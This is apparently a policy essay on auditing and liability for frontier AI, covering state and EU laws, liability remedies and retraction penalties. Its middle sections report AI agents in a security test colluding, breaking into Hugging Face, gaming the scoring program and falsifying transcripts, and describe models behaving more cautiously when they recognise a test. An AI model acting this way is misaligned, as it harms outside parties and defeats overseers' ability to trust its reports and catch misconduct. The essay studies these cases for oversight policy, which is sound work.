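California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

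New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, it gives outsiders more information but does not require an auditor to check it.

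Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The quality of the audits will depend on how long the auditors have and what they can see. The delay should give auditors time to prepare, but on the timetable Brundage and colleagues suggested, even AAL-4 might be feasible before the first audits are due.

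The European Union relies more on public officials. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it requested are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code that accompanies the act asks developers to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator after searching for one.

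The act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. That may be a serious gap, because companies keep some of their most capable systems in-house for months before release and never release others.

| Measure | Outside examination | Closest assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor, with no rules on access or duration | Not fixed, and AAL-1 would probably be enough |
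| California SB 53 | None required | Below AAL-1 |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Below AAL-1 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not fixed by the yearly deadline |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation by the Commission or its experts, when the Commission decides to act | Access could go beyond AAL-1, but only case by case |

The EU's powers are the only ones in the table that let an outsider insist on examining a model without waiting for a scheduled audit. But the law doesn't require the Commission to inspect every developer regularly, so a company that attracts no attention may never be inspected.

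### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test in which AI agents tried to exploit software flaws. Many of the tasks were impossible as written. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked, so that they could cheat. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit limited to public products would not have covered that model.

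OpenAI investigated and also let in three outsiders, whose work METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might cost.

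They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. This was much better evidence than outsiders usually get. For the first two visits, though, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, and they substantially revised their findings.

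They then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. Any auditor with two records of the same events can use this method, because a company would have to make the same omissions in both to escape notice.

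A good deal remained out of reach:

- The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems, only ask for data.
- They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which left out the safeguards, similar behaviour during earlier training, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
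- They did not assess OpenAI's investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen them beforehand and did not check them.

The omissions matter because some of the most important questions were about management. Duball cites a later *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the attack and that the company ignored them. METR could not have established this within the agreed scope, however good its transcripts were. An AAL-2 audit would cover such decisions, but it would take months.

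The evidence was not entirely reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler falsification.

METR also had far too much material to read, so it relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Their analysis ran to more than a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to describe the behaviour of the agents under investigation too charitably. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it could not rule out that the model was being deceptive.

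A model from another developer would have been a better choice if OpenAI had let it see the transcripts. But METR could not have examined this much evidence in six days without AI, and auditors who face thousands of agents will have the same problem.

METR has proposed making such investigations routine. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to keep systematic logs of cases in which agents clearly go against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators of a known incident have an advantage over ordinary auditors because they know roughly when and where to look. But these investigations can't replace regular audits, because they only cover incidents that someone has already noticed.

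### When a model recognises a test

An audit is misleading if a model behaves better for the auditor than for anyone else. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that when users seemed to work for AI companies, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

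The average effects were small, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, was worried that newer models no longer mention in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, which older models sometimes did. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning can't conclude that the model didn't recognise one.

Even occasional misbehaviour becomes hard to detect if a model is usually on its guard. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. The chance of seeing none in 300 tests is

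$$(1 - 0.001)^{300} \approx 0.74.$$

If the model never recognised a test, the chance would be about 5%. The auditor would usually catch the second model and usually miss the first, although both are equally dangerous to customers. More generally, if a model recognises a share $r$ of tests, 300 clean results show only that its real failure rate is probably below

$$\frac{1\%}{1-r},$$

which is 10% when $r$ is 0.9. The trouble is that nobody knows $r$. Transluce's method can show that a model responds to particular clues about the user, but a model may rely on other clues that no one has thought to vary.

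Chiodo proposes sampling how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that a random sample of past interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Samples from real use are the best evidence of how a model behaves now, but only artificial tests can show how it might respond to a situation that hasn't come up yet. An auditor could make the two more alike by building tests from real tasks and checking whether the model behaves differently in the tests than in real use.

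Deeper access may also help. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately performing below its ability. They do not claim that this works reliably, and Steinhardt says the field doesn't really know how to handle models that adapt to the user.

Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that a program would score them, so they tried to deceive it. In the cases METR saw, their stated reason for tampering with records was always to fool the scoring program rather than people. Auditors should therefore look for both extra caution in front of a human observer and cheating to satisfy an automatic scorer.

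### Audits that go out of date

An auditor may need three months to examine a system that the developer replaces after two. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, because changing a filter or connecting a new tool can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

They would schedule each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors could review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the public system continuously. Yearly audits like those in Illinois are much better suited to reviewing management and safety culture than to the other two tasks.

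An audit opinion could also list the facts it depends on, and the auditor would automatically downgrade or withdraw it if one of them changed. Aviation and information security already have versions of this rule. For AI, it is hard to decide which changes should count, and there is no agreed threshold yet. If every small update cancels the opinion, the company will never hold a valid one for long. If the threshold is too high, customers will rely on a report about a system that has since changed substantially.

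Tests also become outdated, because models improve until they pass all of them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standards that fix the purpose of an audit and leave the methods open to frequent revision. Auditors could then keep up with the models, but companies could also more easily shop around for an auditor with undemanding methods. A body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation would reduce that risk.

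Some commercial audits already include regular retesting. Desai describes a product from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the AI Underwriting Company that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are clearly better than annual ones, but a company can change its system several times between tests.

### Capture, trade secrets and the shortage of auditors

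On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Chiodo objects that evaluators who work in the office and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise colleagues who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo audits AI companies and Edwards directs a consulting firm, so both may have a commercial interest in how companies arrange audits. Their concern is consistent with evidence that factory auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

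The higher assurance levels pose a difficulty because they depend on long relationships. An AAL-3 auditor would spend years with the same company. Brundage and colleagues try to compensate by requiring someone other than the company to pay the auditor at that level, and by letting an oversight body read the uncensored report and inspect the audit. Alternatively, one team could gather evidence inside the company, and a second team that has never met the staff could write the opinion.

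Separating auditors from the company's money, as the Gujarat experiment did, would not be enough by itself. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but says its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and admits that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. As long as companies can decide whether to let an auditor in, the auditor has a reason to be tactful, and only a legal right of access would remove it.

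Oversight bodies can also be captured by the AI industry, by auditors or by a government. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding an oversight body from several sources, filling much of its board with people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and letting more than one government appoint members. These precautions are reasonable, but nobody has tried them on an AI regulator.

Companies have better reason to worry about trade secrets. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, and details of how to defeat its safeguards could help criminals. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show their secrets to accountants and potential buyers under strict controls. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use monitored computers, or divide the work so that no single person sees everything. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side revealing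 its secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Control over publication is harder to settle. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, while Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. The Hugging Face report suggests a workable compromise. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. But METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and it stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement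 of what was important, rather than OpenAI's.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise it can't audit that role's work. That seems too strict for an audit that relies on samples, but even a small team needs people who understand AI models, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes biology or another specialised field. Many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or own shares in them.

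Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in specialists from several organisations and give academic researchers extra training. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and specialists would have to disclose any they held. Someone who had recently left an AI company could still help with a narrow technical question.

The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other industries, auditors usually treat a client as a possible threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist firm that audited all six companies in the accord for equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. It would have to take other kinds of work or accept a higher limit.

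Money is a smaller obstacle. At roughly $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six companies would cost about $6 million, and the companies could easily afford them even if the true cost were ten times higher. But spending more won't quickly produce enough experienced auditors without ties to the industry, so it makes sense to send the best ones first to the companies with the most capable models, including models they have no plans to release.

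## Liability: who pays when research or an AI system does harm

Even if an auditor finds that a company takes too few precautions, the company may decide that more would cost too much. Liability changes that calculation by adding the victims' losses to the company's costs.

Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the chance of a harm $H$ by $\Delta p$. If the victims have a chance $q$ of making the company pay in full, the precaution saves the company money when

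$$q \times \Delta p \times H > c.$$

A $1 million precaution that removes a 5% chance of $40 million in harm is worth taking, because it prevents an expected loss of $2 million. But the company gains from it only if $q$, the probability that it has to pay for the harm, is above one half. When victims can't find out what went wrong or can't afford a lawsuit, $q$ may be far lower, and even large awards do little to change the company's behaviour.

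### Falsified research and public money

Individual researchers mainly risk losing their funding. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a misconduct finding in federally funded health research requires a significant departure from accepted practice, as well as the intent or recklessness described earlier. Investigators must show that the allegation is more likely true than not, and they can generally go back only six years. A finding doesn't automatically stop the researcher from getting new grants. Debarment, a ban on federal funding, has separate rules, as HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) explains.

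Universities can lose much more. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money with false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million* describes a 2019 settlement over 30 grants. The government contended that a technician in a lung laboratory had falsified or fabricated the results of mouse experiments, and that Duke had used those results in grant applications and progress reports between 2006 and 2018. Duke could have had to pay up to $600 million in the lawsuit, according to Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case*.

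The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston settled a similar case for $15 million in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* reports that the institute admitted its researchers used six federal grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers used the same image to represent different experiments. The institute also admitted that a supervising researcher had not overseen the others well enough. It received credit for cooperating, partly because it had volunteered further allegations of misconduct. Both institutions settled before a court decided whether they were liable.

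These sums deter less than their size suggests. KFF Health News' *Duke University To Pay $112.5M Over Allegations That Researchers Submitted False Data* reports that the whistleblower in the Duke case linked the suspect data to as much as $200 million in grants. If that figure is right, Duke paid back a little over half the money. It had spent the grants on research, so the rest was not profit, and the National Institutes of Health imposed extra oversight. But Bloomberg Law notes that False Claims Act cases against universities rarely involve tampered data, so a laboratory that falsifies results has little reason to expect one.

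### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers started both cases. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Joseph Thomas, a former Duke employee, pursued the case himself and received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement. Sholto David, a biologist who looks for manipulated images in published papers, received $2.625 million, or 17.5% of the Dana-Farber settlement, though he had never worked there. Outsiders can bring such cases when the evidence is in published papers, but when it exists only in a laboratory's records, an insider usually has to report it.

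The reward raises $q$ by paying the people most likely to know about a fraud. They need some compensation because they may lose their jobs. Some people who commented on the government's new misconduct rules feared that the changes would expose whistleblowers to retaliation.

An AI company could face such a suit if, for example, it misdescribed its safety tests to a federal agency buying its model. An employee who knows that a model endangers the public, but doesn't know of any false claim for government money, can't collect a reward under this act.

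### Why honest mistakes go unpunished

Like the misconduct rules, the False Claims Act does not penalize honest error, because liability requires at least reckless disregard for the truth. A scientist who makes an honest mistake will therefore almost never be barred from funding or have to repay the wasted money, however large the sum.

Scientists find many of their own errors, and a penalty for being wrong would encourage them to keep quiet. Fines would also push researchers towards safe and uninteresting projects, because even careful people get wrong results, especially when the work is difficult.

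This leniency also leaves ordinary carelessness mostly unpunished. A researcher who should have checked a result pays nothing if the failure to check fell short of recklessness. That matters more when one operator can release thousands of results from AI agents without reading them. The law is stricter when carelessness injures people or damages their property, and most claims over AI systems are based on this stricter law.

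### Who could have to pay for an AI agent

An Australian man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, so he gave the job to an AI agent. It allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and cancelled another customer's place. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) uses the case to show how many parties could share the blame when an agent does something worse. These parties include the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it, the business that customised it and the user who gave the instruction.

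Under the law of negligence, a claimant has to show that one of these parties owed them reasonable care, didn't take it, and caused harm as a result. Reasonable care can require more than the industry's usual practice. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) describe a 1932 US case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. AI developers therefore can't excuse carelessness by showing that their competitors are just as careless.

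In a product liability case, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, but in Europe does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

| Party | What could make it negligent | Position under the new EU product rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Releasing a model after poor testing, or ignoring signs of danger | Liable if the model is a defective product or makes another product defective |
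| Operator | Giving an agent too much access or failing to watch it | Liable as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it |
| User | Giving a dangerous instruction | Not liable for the defect, but may receive less compensation if partly at fault |
| Auditor | Signing an opinion without doing the work | Outside the rules, so a claim would need another legal basis |

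Claims against auditors are probably the least certain. The company that hired the auditor may be able to sue for breach of contract, but someone else who relied on the report will often find it harder to show that the auditor owed them a duty.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if US courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers liable without proof of negligence. That makes cases harder to win while there is no agreed standard for reasonable safety practice. But a claimant doesn't always need to understand the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault from the event itself, according to Anat Lior, another law professor. This won't help much when the harm is subtle, as when an agent quietly drops some patients from a medical study.

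### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or people are entitled to expect. If an AI model makes a larger product defective, the seller and the model's developer can both be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A company can't remove this right by contract.

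It is hard for an outsider to prove that a model is defective, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. Companies only have to disclose evidence they possess, so a developer that kept no logs may have nothing to hand over, which is a good reason to require logs by law.

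Companies also escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. Courts will therefore have to decide whether a defect was undiscoverable or the company didn't look hard enough.

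The directive covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses in a bad trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from its AI agent.

It would not have helped Hugging Face either. Only individuals can claim, so a company can't claim when an agent breaks into its systems. Most of the agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI had not put on the market, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service.

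In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have given claimants access to documents about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would help close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, so victims still need another way to get compensation.

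### American statutes and lawsuits

Congress has not settled who would be responsible for an AI disaster, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). After the Hugging Face attack, several senators from both parties went further and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

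California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) names it among the laws that companies running agents should know about.

People are contesting liability for AI harm mostly in court, under older laws. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. In one, a woman says that the chatbot encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The negligence dispute depends on what a company should foresee when millions of people confide in its product.

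Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, used to give technology companies stronger protection. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected that defence for chatbots. A judge also refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). That ruling only lets the case go ahead, but once a suit survives an early motion, the claimant can usually demand internal documents, and many companies would rather settle than hand them over.

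Some victims never sue. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue OpenAI. If nobody else makes a claim, $q$ is zero for that incident, although public officials could still bring a case. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

### A duty to keep safety records

Kierans and colleagues propose that the law require the developer of a frontier model not only to take care, but also to document its safety practices throughout development and disclose the records to an independent auditor. The records would include the risks the developer assessed, its test results, its reasons for important safety decisions, and its plans for halting development if a risk became unacceptable. After an accident, a court could compare what the developer knew with what it did.

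Under negligence law, a company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence against itself, while one that never tested can say it didn't know. A law requiring companies to test their models and record the results would correct this problem, because a missing record would itself be a breach.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that many developers already seem to be breaching their duty of care. A voluntary US government framework suggests having a plan to stop developing or deploying a dangerous system, and many companies appeared not to have one. A court might well treat the framework as evidence of what is reasonable, but voluntary guidance is still far from a legal duty.

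The other danger is that record-keeping becomes a ritual. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, which had formal safety procedures before the Fukushima disaster but habitually overlooked uncomfortable knowledge. An auditor must also be able to request records that the company would rather not show. In a letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face investigation, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites reports that the company let outside investigators see data from only one week of the operation. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks.

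### When the harm is larger than the company

Even perfect records and a sympathetic court can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. Take a company that could spend $50 million on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is

$$0.01 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million},$$

so society gains $50 million on average if the company takes the precaution. But the company has only $2 billion in assets. If the disaster happens, the victims can take all of that and nothing more. Even if they are certain to win in court, the company's expected payment is

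$$0.01 \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$20\text{ million}.$$

It saves $30 million by skipping the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, since a judgment against it can't recover the full loss. With assets $A$, the condition for taking care becomes

$$q \times \Delta p \times \min(H, A) > c.$$

Here the company needs more than $5 billion in assets before the precaution pays for itself. Raising the damages from $10 billion to $100 billion makes no difference, because the company couldn't pay either sum.

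The richest AI companies have far more than $5 billion, but they have the same problem with larger disasters. A 0.01% chance of $1 trillion in harm is also an expected loss of $100 million, and a company with $100 billion in assets would expect to pay only $10 million of it. Many managers would take the precaution anyway, because they don't want to hurt anyone or lose their own jobs, but liability is meant to influence the ones who wouldn't.

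### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require the company to have insurance for the full $10 billion before it operates. An insurer that prices the risk accurately would charge at least $100 million for cover without the precaution and much less with it. The company then saves about $100 million in premiums by spending $50 million, so it takes the precaution.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place, which is one reason insurers might want audits. It also requires more than $3 billion of cover. If insurers will sell only $2 billion, the precaution saves the company $20 million in premiums and $20 million in expected payments from its own assets, which is less than the $50 million it costs.

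It is doubtful that insurers would sell that much coverage, because they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported growing interest in policy exclusions for AI.

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has capped the American nuclear industry's liability for a radiation accident at the most that insurance can cover. Victims can expect quick compensation up to that amount, but an accident can do more damage than the cap covers. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap for AI developers that obtain federal safety certification, partly to make certification more acceptable to the AI industry.

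That bargain could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. With a $3 billion cap, even a developer with $100 billion in assets would face an expected liability of only $30 million for the disaster in the example, so it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on preventing it. The certifiers would have to require the precaution.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it even if they were careful. Many legal systems apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that it should also apply to advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model law that would apply it in this way.

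The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, would limit the rule to catastrophes that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. It would cover only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers.

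Strict liability would raise $q$, perhaps by a lot, because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and the evidence of it is usually inside the company. It would also remove the incentive not to look for dangers, because a developer would pay whether or not it had known of them. But it wouldn't increase the company's assets, so the company in the example, which was already certain to lose in court, would still skip the precaution. The model law does help when several frontier developers contributed to a disaster, because victims could recover everything from the richest.

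The hardest objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For five years, their developers would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, even if someone else had altered the model. Some developers would probably stop releasing weights. Supporters of strict liability may think this is right for a dangerous model, but researchers would also lose useful models they need to examine.

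### Penalties for near misses

A third approach is to charge companies for incidents that could have become disasters. Near misses are more common than disasters, and a company can usually afford the penalty.

Suppose the same $50 million precaution also removes a 20% chance of a near miss. The company already expects to save $20 million by avoiding the disaster, so the penalty has to supply another $30 million of incentive. A fine of more than

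$$\frac{\$30\text{ million}}{0.20} = \$150\text{ million}$$

is enough if the authorities learn of every near miss. If they learn of only half, it has to exceed $300 million. Either way, a company with $2 billion can pay.

Liability is difficult to enforce because incidents are hard to find out about. Fortune (2026) points out that the public knows about the Hugging Face attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue for better reporting rules. Fining companies for every near miss would give them a strong reason to hide them, so the penalty for concealment has to be much higher than the fine for a reported incident. If a company has a 25% chance of being caught, it will prefer to report and pay $150 million only if the penalty for concealment exceeds $600 million.

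Even honest companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Tech Policy Press recounts that Anthropic discovered three intrusions by its own models only when it reviewed old test runs. A company should probably pay less if its own search uncovers an incident, or it will stop searching. Fines should also apply only when an agent reaches other people's systems or otherwise endangers outsiders. Misbehaviour inside a sealed test gives the developer useful information, and fining the company for it would discourage testing.

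Criminal law may not currently fill the gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that the UK's 1990 computer-crime law may not clearly cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for a new corporate offence, which might cover cases where the victim doesn't sue.

### Choosing between the remedies

Near-miss penalties seem the most practical place to start, provided reporting is compulsory. They don't require insurers to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and regulators can learn from each case. Strict liability is a sensible addition for large harms because it removes the worst problems of proof. Compulsory insurance would be most useful for companies with few assets, but lawmakers first need to find out how much cover insurers will sell.

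If a regulator already knows that a particular precaution is worth its cost, requiring it is better than relying on liability. Liability is more useful where the company understands its own risks better than any official does.

Another possibility is to license individual engineers. The legal scholar Sharma proposes that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial products, as doctors do to practise, and could lose it for malpractice. Sharma points to the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic, many with basic errors in their training or testing. A licensed engineer could refuse a reckless order with the profession's support, and the threat of losing the licence would be just as strong if the employer went bankrupt. The main objection is that a professional body needs agreed standards to enforce, and AI engineering has few. Sharma thinks a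 profession would help to create them.

### Could an AI system itself be liable?

Today's AI systems are not legal persons, so nobody can sue one. But the law already gives rights and duties to things that aren't human, such as companies. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, discuss amending the law to place duties directly on AI systems. This may require treating them as legal actors of some kind, though not necessarily giving them the rights of a person.

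Limited standing is easiest to justify when an agent causes harm although everyone around it took reasonable care. Under negligence law, the victim then gets nothing. If the agent had its own legal duties and a fund to pay claims, the victim could claim from the fund without working out whether the developer, the host or the user was to blame. With a clear list of duties, developers would also know what to train agents to do. But Kolt and colleagues point out that developers can train agents to follow the law as if they were human, whether or not the law formally applies to them.

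There are practical problems with holding an agent liable. Much of the law depends on what a person intended, and Kolt and colleagues warn that this idea may not suit AI systems. An agent also has no money except what somebody gives it. If its fund holds $1 million, the expected payment for the disaster in the example falls from $20 million to

$$0.01 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$10{,}000.$$

A company could deliberately make such agents judgment-proof by creating a thousand of them, giving each a small fund and letting them take the risks. Suspending or restricting an agent may still be useful inside a system of agents, but it doesn't compensate the people harmed.

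The more serious concern is that giving an agent legal standing would hide human responsibility. People chose the agent's training, gave it access and decided to run it, and they could avoid answering for those choices by blaming the agent. Under the Future of Life Institute's model law, an AI system is therefore not a legal person, and a developer can never defend itself by saying that the system acted on its own or seemed to have intentions.

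Limited legal standing for AI agents would be less objectionable if victims could claim against an agent's fund as well as against the people and companies behind it, though most of the benefit would then come from the fund. A law that required operators to insure their agents and pay for harm without proof of fault would compensate the same victims and make clear who is responsible for the agent.

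## Reputation and penalties for AI agents that can be copied

Most faulty research never leads to a lawsuit, but it can still seriously damage a scientist's career if colleagues stop citing, funding or hiring them. Researchers can measure part of that damage because journals retract papers publicly.

### What a retraction costs a scientist

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin et al., 2013) followed 1,737 authors who each had a single retracted paper. It compared their earlier, unretracted papers with other people's papers that had been cited at the same rate. When someone other than the author had reported the problem, the earlier papers received 6.9% fewer citations a year on average. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five. These authors had about 26 earlier papers each, so the losses added up to almost as many citations as the retracted paper lost.

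Lu and colleagues detected no loss to scientists' earlier papers when the scientists had reported the error themselves. People probably report innocent errors more readily than fraud, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, the result should encourage scientists to report their own errors, since only 22% of the retractions began with such a report.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that citations to a scientist's earlier work fell by 10% after a retraction. Citations fell more for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones when the cause was fraud or misconduct, but by about the same amount when it was an honest mistake. Fame therefore doesn't seem to protect a scientist's other papers from suspicion after misconduct, although a single retraction rarely ends an eminent career. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals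 the demographics of scientific retractions* reports that 2,332 of the most-cited scientists in the United States, or 2.8%, have at least one retraction.

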